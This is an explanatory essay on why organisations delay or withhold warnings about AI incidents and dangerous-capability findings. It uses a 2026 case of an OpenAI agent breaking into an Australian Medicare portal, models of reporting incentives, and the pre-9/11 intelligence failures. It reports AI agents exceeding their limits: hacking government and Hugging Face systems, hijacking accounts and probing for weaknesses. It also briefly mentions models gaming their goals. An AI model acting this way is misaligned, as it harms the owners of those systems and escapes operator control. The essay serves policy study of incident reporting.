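# Why institutions withhold safety warnings, and how to get AI incidents and dangerous-capability findings reported promptly

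## What is withheld, and who needs it

Organisations that learn of a danger often don't warn the people who could act on it, or warn them too late. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI model that works through a task by itself, using software tools) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister told the public on 24 September.

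The agency, Services Australia, needed to know first, because any other intruder could have taken the same route until it repaired the portal. Other companies that run such agents had reason to search their own records for similar incidents. The Australian government needed to find out whether this was one mishap or part of a pattern. The public could wait a little longer, since an early announcement would have revealed the vulnerability before it was fixed, but three months was too long.

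Institutions were withholding warnings long before AI. Before September 2001, US intelligence agencies kept information relevant to the coming attacks from one another, and states have hidden disease outbreaks to protect their trade. With AI, the practical question is which incentives would get the companies that build the models, the organisations that test them and governments to tell each other promptly what went wrong and what the models can do.

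### Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits its operator had set. Counting only harm might leave out the case of an agent that hacked an Australian government server when its task was to research medical spending. The government said that the agent had accessed no personal information, and *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the information it reached "not particularly sensitive".

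The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented there, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the target, as when somebody steals a model, poisons its training data, or hides instructions in text that the model will read. In the second, AI is the source, and harm follows from misuse (a person gets a model's help with a biological weapon) or malfunction (a model games its goal, or fails while running critical infrastructure). *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin announcing the workshop report, keeps both categories and adds "unintended actions" to the second. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies now use instead of AI.

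The split matters for reporting because it changes who the victim is. A lab (a company that develops the most capable models, called a "frontier developer" in the laws) is the victim when its model is stolen, and it can use companies' existing routes for reporting hacks. When a lab's own agent does the hacking, the victim is somebody else, who may not know about it, and those routes are poorly suited to reporting it. For example, OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server and went to an address where members of the public send tips about such flaws.

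A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose an engineer mistakenly leaves a test machine connected to the internet, and a colleague unplugs it before any agent uses the connection. Nobody is harmed, but people can learn as much from the mistake as if an agent had used the connection. Definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an incident with AI as its source requires actual harm. Federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), defines incidents by uninstructed actions that break an operator's controls and has a separate term for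 near misses. Two labs with identical records could therefore report quite different numbers of incidents.

Minor events are worth reporting partly because they can precede major ones. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May 2026, nearly two months before the main break-in there. The May episode was already an incident by the definition above, since the agents broke limits, but knowing about it would have been useful mainly as a warning of the July break-in.

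A dangerous-capability finding is a test result showing that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack. It differs from the other two because nothing has happened yet. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that begins with a hazard, which is a condition of the system itself. An event, either a near miss or a harm, comes only after the hazard meets an outside environment in which it could do damage. A capability finding comes at the start of that sequence, so there is no victim to notify and no trace on anyone else's server. The Australian government could in principle have caught the Medicare break-in itself, and its inquiry was to examine why its security agencies had not. Outsiders have nothing to catch with a capability finding, so they depend on the people who ran the test to report it.

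Spreading the finding may also create an information hazard, which is the danger that true information helps someone do harm. For example, a full account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could help someone else design one. Telling everyone at once is a reasonable default when a flaw has already been repaired, but not for a finding like this. It may be right to give a government the method, give other labs enough to test their own models, and tell the public only that the danger exists and what the lab is doing about it. But an information hazard is also a convenient reason for silence, and outsiders cannot judge whether the reason is good without seeing the finding.

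### Holders and receivers

Labs hold most of the warnings, because they keep the records of what their agents did in training and in internal tests. Evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, hold others. Some are private firms, such as the security company Irregular, and because they work for several labs they can see things that no single lab sees. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached outside systems during its tests, and that it described the breaches as one issue. The issue would have looked like a local accident to any one of the four companies on its own.

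Governments also have evaluators. The American one is CAISSI, a centre within NIST that tests advanced models and was called CAISI until 2026. Australia has an AI Safety Institute. Regulators get most of their information from others, but once they receive a report, they too hold a warning and must decide whom to tell.

Affected parties need technical detail quickly to fix the vulnerability and work out what the agent took. Other labs need to know the cause, since they may share it. A government needs enough information to compare cases and decide whether to intervene. The public needs an account that lets people judge the companies and the officials who oversee them, but it can usually leave out the detail an attacker would want.

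No single party is likely to have all the information about AI incidents. Wei and Heim draw a comparison with collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. One study estimated that 91 percent of these collisions reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of all reports and added detail to another 7 percent that someone else had already submitted. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered among developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users. They are reasoning by analogy, though the Irregular episode fits their forecast.

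### Sharing, reporting and response

People use several words interchangeably for passing on a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the clearest attempt to distinguish them. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
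|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, with no event needed to start it | After an event that meets a set definition, within a set time | As soon as somebody identifies an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Who takes part | Labs, researchers, governments | Regulators and other oversight bodies | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

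The Medicare case shows that one event can call for all three. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was response, because it told the owner of a server about a security hole in it. A formal notice to whichever Australian authority oversees AI or cybersecurity would have been reporting. Telling Anthropic and Google how the agent had got around its limits, so that they could test for the same behaviour, would have been sharing. Doing one does not accomplish the others, but a company that has only emailed a single agency can truthfully say that it "notified the government".

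The Forum mainly argues that mixing up the three damages each of them. If telling a competitor about a weakness automatically triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will tell competitors less. If the definition of a reportable incident is very broad, serious cases get lost among trivial ones, and if it is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. The Forum would therefore leave most near misses and other early signals to voluntary sharing and require reports only for events above a clear threshold. It also points out that requiring reports does not give the recipient the capacity to act on them.

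The Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that would carry the duties, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow. The Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting, according to its slides for the NIST workshop. But people without that interest support part of the argument. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims require conflicting designs. People do not volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them for it. Wei and Heim therefore propose separate systems for the two aims. Their proposal is compatible with the Forum's scheme but leaves open where the threshold for a mandatory report should lie, and the companies' preference is weak evidence on that question because of their interest in narrow duties.

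### Three delays

Detection delay is the time from an event until the responsible organisation notices it. Notification delay is the time from noticing the event until the organisation tells those affected or the authorities. Publication delay is the time from noticing the event until the public hears about it.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Step in the Medicare case | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
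| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has documented the event | Detection: up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Notification: at least 29 days |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | Publication: at least 43 days |

ABC News reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 July, but the tabled documents and OpenAI's account both date it to June.

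The figures are given as "up to" or "at least" because 12 August is only the date by which OpenAI had recorded the event. If someone there noticed it a week earlier, the detection delay is a week shorter and the other two delays are a week longer. Outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI noticed without its internal records, which complicates any rule that counts a reporting deadline from when an organisation becomes aware of an event. Such a rule on its own also gives organisations no reason to detect events sooner.

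Delays can differ widely even within one company. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agent was behind the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (Stimson, 2026), compared with nearly eight weeks for the Medicare portal. A delay can also involve more than one organisation. Services Australia had OpenAI's email for the last two weeks before the Medicare announcement, and the tabled messages show government staff worrying that the company would go public before they were ready.

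Some delay comes from checking whether a warning is correct. Services Australia's security staff opened the email on 11 September and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw was real. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines will produce hasty and unreliable reports if they assume the analysis of causes is finished. This is a fair objection to requiring a full explanation within days, but a much weaker objection to requiring a short first notice with the explanation to follow.

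### Forms of withholding

An organisation can withhold a warning by not looking for the danger, telling no one about it, reporting it late, reporting too little, or failing to pass on a report it receives.

Not knowing about an incident is not always a fault, but it starts to resemble withholding when an organisation has the records, has a reason to search them, and prefers not to. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in through a retrospective review of what the tabled documents describe as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Had it not run the review, it could have truthfully said that it knew of no such event.

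Not telling is the hardest form of withholding to study, because the public record includes only cases that somebody eventually disclosed or discovered. There is therefore good evidence about late disclosure but very little about information that stayed secret. The known cases from 2026 can't be treated as a complete count.

Irregular's four clients are the clearest example of late disclosure. The firm had told all four by the end of July, but they disclosed separately, and Google, the last to do so, disclosed about seven weeks after Irregular warned it. Irregular itself disclosed too little. On 7 August, when three of the labs had confirmed their part, a reporter asked the firm whether any other clients had had the same problem. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm said its investigation was continuing and it could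 not go into details. Irregular later said that it had already told a fourth lab in July.

A warning can also be inadequate because the recipient does not understand what happened. OpenAI's email to Services Australia offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that until a technical briefing on 22 September, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing.

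Some reports arrive but go no further. The Frontier Model Forum traces some of these failures to vague mandates, under which nobody has the job of receiving a given kind of warning or acting on it. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Services Australia's security team checked once a day. Nine days passed between the email and when the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in, and the government was responsible for most of that delay. Albanese called the way OpenAI had given notice unacceptable, and the company conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

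## Why silence can pay for whoever holds a warning

An organisation can withhold a warning without malice or incompetence, because it bears most of the burden of reporting a danger while other people get most of the benefit. As a simple model, suppose a lab has learned of an incident and must decide whether to report it.

- C is what reporting costs the lab: penalties, lawsuits, lost reputation, help to rivals.
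- b is what the lab itself gains by reporting.
- q is the chance that the matter comes out anyway.
- F is what the lab loses if the matter comes out after it kept silent.
- W is the benefit of the report to everyone else.

A lab that reports ends up with b − C. A lab that stays silent expects to lose q × F. Reporting is therefore the better choice for the lab only if

C < b + qF

Other people may gain a great deal from the warning, but they don't pay the lab for it, so their gain, W, does not appear in the lab's calculation.

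If C = 10, b = 1, q = 0.2, F = 20 and W = 50 (the amounts could be in millions of dollars), reporting costs the lab 10 − 1 = 9, and silence costs it 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. The lab saves 5 by staying silent, and everyone else misses out on 50. The table shows the value at which changing one term alone would lead the lab to report.

| Term | Value in the example | The lab reports if the value is |
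|---|---|---|
| C, cost of reporting | 10 | below 5 |
| b, the lab's own benefit | 1 | above 6 |
| q, chance of exposure | 0.2 | above 0.45 |
| F, cost of exposure after silence | 20 | above 45 |
| W, benefit to everyone else | 50 | no value is high enough |

Several smaller changes can together lead the lab to report. With C at 8, q at 0.3 and F at 25, it reports because 8 is less than 8.5. But F is multiplied by q, so a heavy penalty does little when exposure is unlikely. If only one such incident in fifty came out, F would have to exceed 450 for the lab to report.

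A fine for the incident itself makes silence more attractive, because the lab pays it for certain if it reports but only with probability q if it keeps quiet. Add a fine of 5 to the example, and C rises to 15 and F to 25. Reporting now costs the lab 14 and silence costs it 5, so the advantage of silence has grown from 5 to 9. Only a penalty for hiding the incident raises F without raising C. This is the main argument for a safe harbour, a promise to reduce or waive punishment for those who report under set conditions. Pilots who report their own mistakes get limited immunity of this kind, and the economists Laxminarayan and Malani have modelled a similar choice for states that fear losing trade if they report an outbreak.

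Computer security offers some evidence about the size of C. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, cite stock-market data showing that some breaches cause a statistically significant fall in a company's market value. A company also loses control of what it reports. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, recount that in 2003 Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, after accusing it of leaking the company's findings to potential competitors.

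The benefit b is probably smaller for labs than for ordinary victims of hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, companies notify the police in the hope of seeing the culprits caught and recovering some of their losses, and they notify other companies in the hope of improving everyone's security. A lab whose own agent did the hacking has no outside culprit to catch and no losses to recover.

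The chance of exposure, q, is close to zero for many dangerous-capability findings, because they leave no trace on anyone else's server. Even a severe penalty for concealment then does little to deter it, and the decision depends mainly on C and b.

The model is too harsh in describing a lab as calculating and without a conscience. People at labs may report a danger because they do not want strangers to be harmed, and that wish can count as part of b. But a lab that reports for this reason still suffers losses that a less scrupulous rival avoids.

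### Choosing not to look

Before a lab can decide whether to report an incident, it has to decide whether to search for incidents. Suppose a legislature raises the penalty for hiding a known incident, so that F goes from 20 to 60. A lab that knows of the incident now reports it, because it would lose 12 on average by staying silent and 9 by reporting. A lab that never searched its records has hidden nothing, so it still loses only 20 if the incident comes out, or 4 on average. Under the old penalty, a lab that knew would have stayed silent and also lost 4 on average, so it was no worse off for knowing. Under the new one, a lab that knows loses 9 and a lab that doesn't know expects to lose 4, even before counting the expense of the search. The higher penalty therefore leads labs to report the incidents they know about, but it also gives them a reason not to search for others.

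Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse this effect for companies that can study the dangers of their own products. Given what companies already know, a duty to disclose is better because customers can use the information. But companies learn more when disclosure is voluntary, since they can keep quiet about unfavourable results. In the model, this extra knowledge can be valuable enough to make the voluntary rule better for society.

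Strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless, can change the result. In the working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) find that it makes companies indifferent about revealing a risk, and the two disclosure rules then have the same effect. They find that the conflict remains when a company pays only for harm that its negligence caused. The finding on strict liability is encouraging, but it concerns products and their buyers, and the victims of a rogue agent may have bought nothing from the lab. They would also have to discover the harm and trace it to its source before they could hold the lab liable.

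A more direct remedy is to remove the reward for ignorance. If a lab lost 60 whenever an unreported incident came to light, whether or not it had known about the incident, it would lose 12 on average by not looking. It would lose 9 plus the cost of the search by looking and reporting, so it would do better to look if the search cost less than 3.

An earlier paper, Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), is more favourable to a duty to disclose. It distinguishes information that can make a thing more valuable from mere foreknowledge, which has no such social value. In its model, people gather too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Only buyers may need to be allowed to keep silent to have a reason to investigate. A lab resembles the seller, but its safety test results are more than foreknowledge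 because people can use them to prevent harm, so less testing would be a loss. How much testing a duty to report would discourage is an empirical question that cannot be settled with either model. The effect has some limit, since labs also test their AI systems so that they can sell products that work.

### Waiting for certainty

A lab that intends to report may still gain by delaying. In this example, the penalty for concealment is still 60, and a lab sees signs of an incident that have a 40 percent chance of being real. A week of checking would settle the matter. If the lab reports at once, it loses 10 whether or not the alarm is true and gains back 1 if it is, for an average loss of 9.6. If it waits, it will have to report only if the incident turns out to be real. Even with a 2 percent chance that a real incident becomes public during the week and brings the full penalty of 60, the lab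 loses about 4.0 on average by waiting.

Economists call the difference the option value of waiting. Smith notes in the Stanford slides *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that this value also arises when a company knows that a public release of information is coming. The lab benefits from waiting, while the people at risk bear the consequences of the delay. If a week's work leaves the matter in doubt, the lab will have the same reason to wait another week.

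Making false alarms less damaging to the lab would help. If the lab's loss from withdrawing a mistaken first notice were only 0.5 instead of 10, its average loss from reporting at once would be 3.9, slightly less than from waiting. Withdrawing a confidential first notice marked as unconfirmed might do almost as little damage.

### Treating silence as bad news

In the model so far, a silent lab faces no consequences unless the incident comes out. But perhaps outsiders should draw conclusions from the silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can stay silent but cannot lie. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying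 "at least three". Likewise, a buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's words, the seller does best by telling the whole truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same outcome for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misreport them, with the buyer following a policy of "extreme skepticism".

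The process by which silence collapses is called unravelling, and Smith illustrates it with students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer would estimate the silent students' average at 2.9, so those between 2.9 and 3.8 gain by revealing theirs. The average of those still silent is then 2.45, so students above that reveal theirs too, and this continues down to the lowest grades.

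If incidents worked like this, a law against lying would be enough. Any lab that published nothing about its incidents would look as bad as the worst lab, so every lab except the worst would publish. Suspicion of silence is sometimes justified. In August 2026 the evaluator Irregular declined to say whether its tests had affected any more clients, and they had in fact affected a fourth lab.

But outsiders can draw the conclusion only if, as Milgrom states, they can detect that information is missing. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer, which later economists developed, is that a manager may have no information and no way to prove it. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or withholding bad news, so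 managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

An example shows how much cover this gives. Let labs' safety records run evenly from 0, the worst, to 100, and let p be the chance that a lab has not examined its own record. A lab that knows its record publishes if the record is better than what outsiders assume about a silent lab. The silent group is a mixture of ignorant labs, whose records average 50, and informed labs with bad records. Call the cut-off T. It must equal the average record of the silent group:

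T = [50p + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

If half the labs don't know their own record, T is about 41, so about 41 percent of the labs that do know it hide it, and outsiders rate even the worst of them at 41. If one lab in ten doesn't know, T falls to 24. Even if only one in a hundred doesn't know, the worst 9 percent of informed labs can still hide. The outsiders' estimates in this example are correct on average.

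Labs that choose not to look therefore also make it easier for other labs to conceal what they have found. A rule requiring every lab to search its records at set intervals would turn up incidents and also lower p, so outsiders could reasonably treat silence as a worse sign than they can now.

Unravelling also stops early when disclosure has a cost, even if everyone knows that the holder is informed. If publishing cost each lab the equivalent of 10 points on the same scale, labs with records below 20 would stay silent. Outsiders would rate the silent labs at 10 on average, which is what a lab with a record of 20 would have left after publishing. Smith considers cost the likelier explanation where managers clearly have the information.

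Real audiences may also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. This was a simple laboratory game, but the public is in a worse position than the players because it gets no feedback about incidents that stay hidden.

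However, managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites a finding by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of this type cannot explain how often managers forecast it. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear that shareholders will sue over a delay. Those motives belong in b and F, and they suggest that the bare model overstates how often staying silent is the better choice.

### Free-riding on other companies' warnings

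Another problem is that each lab would like to receive warnings from other labs without supplying any. Around 2000, the US government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), where companies exchange information about hacking. Economists modelled these exchanges and reached opposite conclusions.

Gordon and colleagues consider two companies that each choose how much to spend on security. Each wants to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach, and information from the other lowers its chance of a breach. Sharing information has no direct cost. They also assume that a breach at one company neither helps nor hurts the other, which removes the most obvious motive for secrecy, but the companies still free-ride.

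In their simplest case, information from the partner replaces the company's own spending one for one. Suppose each company would spend 10 on its own. If an outside body makes each share half of what it learns, each spends 6.67 and gets the other 3.33 from its partner, so both have the protection of 10 for less money. If one company then stops sharing, its partner receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. The company that stopped still receives half of that, so it needs to spend only 5, saving 1.67. The partner gets nothing in return for sharing and has no reason to continue, so both end up spending 10 again.

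Gordon and colleagues show that enforced sharing also lowers total costs under more general conditions. It does not always make companies safer, because a company may cut its own spending by more than the shared information makes up for. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when companies can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that nobody shares anything.

They propose charging each member for the losses its partner actually suffers, minus a fixed sum equal to the losses the partner would expect if both behaved ideally. In the reporting inequality, this makes W count for the holder itself. The scheme requires an organiser who knows every member's risks and can verify its losses, which would be hard for AI labs to arrange when nobody has much experience of what incidents cost. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified no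 one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent notified an ISAC. These figures fit the theory, but they don't show whether the cause was free-riding, embarrassment or indifference.

Gal-Or and Ghose also model competition and customers. Two companies sell similar products, choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing risks leaks that drive customers away. But when one company shares information with the other, customers feel safer buying from the company that receives it. Demand for that company's product rises and it can charge more, so the company that shared is under less pressure to cut its own prices. In this model, when one company shares more, the other shares and invests more. The companies also share more when their products compete more closely.

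The optimistic result depends heavily on its assumptions. One is that when nobody is sharing, a company that starts to share a little gains more through demand than it loses through leaks, which almost guarantees some sharing. If sharing instead lowered demand for the other company's product, Gal-Or and Ghose find that the companies would share nothing. Even in the favourable case they never share everything, and a body acting for society as a whole would have to offer them further incentives.

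The pessimistic model seems closer to the truth for AI labs, at least for technical warnings. If a lab tells a competitor how an agent escaped its limits, customers who never hear about the warning cannot reward the lab for it. Gordon and colleagues left out rivalry, which would give labs more reason to stay silent, because a lab may win customers when a competitor has an incident. A dangerous-capability finding can also show rivals what is technically possible. Smith notes that companies tend to withhold good news about themselves when it would lead competitors to produce more.

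### Bad news inside an organisation

All these models treat the holder of a warning as a single decision-maker. In a company, an engineer or contractor notices something odd, and someone several levels higher decides whether to report it. The news has to reach that person, and people dislike delivering bad news.

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in experiments published in 1970. They arranged for a student to learn that another participant had a telephone message and that either good or bad news was waiting. Students told the participant what kind of news it was more readily when it was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, from "keeping mum" about undesirable messages. The students had not caused the bad news and had no career at stake, so the reluctance does not depend on fear of punishment. An employee who reports a failed safeguard to the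 manager who approved it has much more to lose.

The reporting inequality also applies to that employee, but with different values. C is a damaged relationship or the suspicion of having caused the problem, and b may be close to zero. Most of F would fall on the company. So a lab could have strong legal reasons to report and still employ people who each have good reason to keep quiet.

Even slight reluctance can stop a warning that has to pass through several people. If there are four and each has an 80 percent chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 41 percent of the time. Each person may also soften it a little for the next. A direct line from staff to whoever decides on reports would remove some of these steps, but it wouldn't reduce the first person's hesitation.

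Sometimes nobody gives a warning because no one person knows enough to recognize the problem, not because anyone is reluctant. Suppose one employee sees unusual network traffic, another knows that somebody misconfigured a test machine, and a third has a puzzling email from an outside company. Suppose also that the chance of a serious incident was 1 percent before any of these clues, and that each clue is ten times as likely with an incident as without one. Someone with one clue should put the chance at about 9 percent, which many people would not think worth reporting. Someone with all three should put it at about 91 percent, if the clues are independent of one another. The company has the evidence for a warning, but until the clues reach the same person, its managers can truthfully say they were unaware of an incident.

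## Intelligence agencies: rules that reward keeping information

Before 11 September 2001, US agencies held separate clues to the attacks, and the rules made it unlikely that anyone would put them together. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which gathers intelligence abroad, knew that Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two al-Qaeda members who would be among the hijackers, had connections to the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates terrorism at home, could have searched for the men, who used their real names in the United States. Two weeks before the attacks, the FBI's New York office received a request to find Mihdhar.

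### What the CIA knew and when the FBI learned it

In early January 2000, the CIA knew that both men had travelled to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, for a meeting of suspected terrorists. Its officers learned that month that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. These dates come from an internal inquiry, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005). On 5 January, an FBI officer on loan to the CIA's Counterterrorist Center drafted a message telling the FBI about the men's travel. Nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. Another officer cabled colleagues the same day that the FBI already had the information. The inquiry could neither confirm this nor rule it out, and it found no sign that anyone had checked.

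Between January and March, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the men's travel. A few of the readers were FBI officers on loan, but the investigators who could have acted on the information did not know it.

Another lapse happened between a CIA officer and an FBI agent who were on friendly terms. In October 2000, al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole, an American warship in Yemen, killing 17 sailors. In January 2001, an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI looked at a photograph from a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and was 90 percent certain that it showed a man who had helped direct the bombing. This made Mihdhar, who had been at the same meeting, look much more suspicious. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the informant spoke almost no English and the FBI agent did not understand his languages. The CIA officer was short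 of time and usually did not translate for the agent. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that FBI investigators could not read.

On 11 June 2001, analysts from both agencies met the FBI's Cole investigators in New York and showed them surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur. The investigators asked why anyone had been following these people. An FBI analyst had found reports from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the investigators would have recognised from an earlier case. She kept this to herself because the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst in the room knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him, and he later explained that he was not authorised to answer FBI questions about CIA information.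 Mihdhar, who had left the United States a year earlier, received a new visa two days after the meeting and flew to New York on 4 July.

A colleague had asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the old cables in her free time, and on 21 August she recognised their importance. A week later, FBI headquarters sent its New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but marked it "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

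| Information | When the CIA had it | When FBI headquarters or investigators learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's US visa | January 2000 | Late August 2001 | About 19 months |
| Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | March 2000 | Late August 2001 | About 17 months |
| Mihdhar's link to an organiser of the Cole bombing | January 2001 | After the attacks | At least 8 months |

Faster sharing might have prevented the attacks, but nobody can be sure. The Commission argues that the authorities could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and that detaining them could have derailed the plot. A search starting in March 2000 would have had about 18 months to find the men, while the Commission thinks one starting in late August 2001 would have needed luck.

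### The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest

The FBI also failed to pass warnings along internally. In July 2001, an agent in Phoenix, Arizona, noticed that many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in the state. He wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to such schools, and asked headquarters to list the schools, contact them, consult other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. Nobody acted on these recommendations, and the headquarters managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after the attacks. The agent was worried about explosives on a plane rather than suicide pilots, and the 9/11 Commission doubts that a prompt response would have uncovered the plot. But a prompt response might have led headquarters to take the next case more seriously.

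In August, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The agent on the case suspected that he planned to hijack a plane and wanted to search his laptop. Headquarters thought there was too little evidence for a criminal warrant. An intelligence warrant required evidence that Moussaoui was acting for a foreign power, which could be a terrorist organisation. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but headquarters did not consider this enough.

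The FBI could have obtained the missing evidence before the attacks. It asked Britain for help on 21 August, but British officials did not treat the request as a priority. On 13 September, they received intelligence that Moussaoui had attended an al-Qaeda camp in Afghanistan and passed it on the same day. Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist already cooperating with US investigators, also recognised him from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks.

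George Tenet, the director of the CIA, heard about the arrest on 23 August in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not discuss it with the White House or the FBI. The Commission found no evidence that the FBI's acting director heard about it before the attacks. On 4 September, FBI headquarters sent other agencies a summary that left out the agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking. Headquarters also forbade the Minneapolis office to give its fuller report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a supervisor sent the agent to the local FAA office to provide the missing details in person.

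### The misread "wall"

People sometimes withheld information because they believed the rules were stricter than they were. A 1978 law allowed a special court to approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. Other courts held that the primary purpose of this surveillance had to be intelligence, so prosecutors could not use it to avoid the requirements for an ordinary criminal warrant. In 1995, Attorney General Janet Reno issued procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors and regulated how it did so. The procedures did not restrict what FBI agents could tell each other.

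The 9/11 Commission found that officials misapplied these procedures almost immediately. The Justice Department office that handled applications to the surveillance court made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe that they could not share anything from this surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and eventually that the ban covered all intelligence. People called the resulting barriers "the wall". Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that information was not flowing as intended, but the misunderstanding persisted.

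It directly affected the search for Mihdhar. One of the Cole investigators read the request to find him and wanted to help. The analyst who had written it replied that a criminal investigator could not take part, and she believed he had to destroy his copy. He answered in an angry email that "someday someone will die". The agents with the most relevant experience stayed out of the search because of a rule that did not apply to them. The Commission concluded that the investigator could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and that the NSA had approved giving him its information.

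People who are unsure of a rule have good reason to follow the strictest version they have heard, because they may lose their career for sharing too much but can defend sharing too little as caution. Rules that allow AI labs to exchange warnings would therefore need to state plainly what staff may share, and staff would need a quick way to resolve doubts.

### Why agencies kept information to themselves

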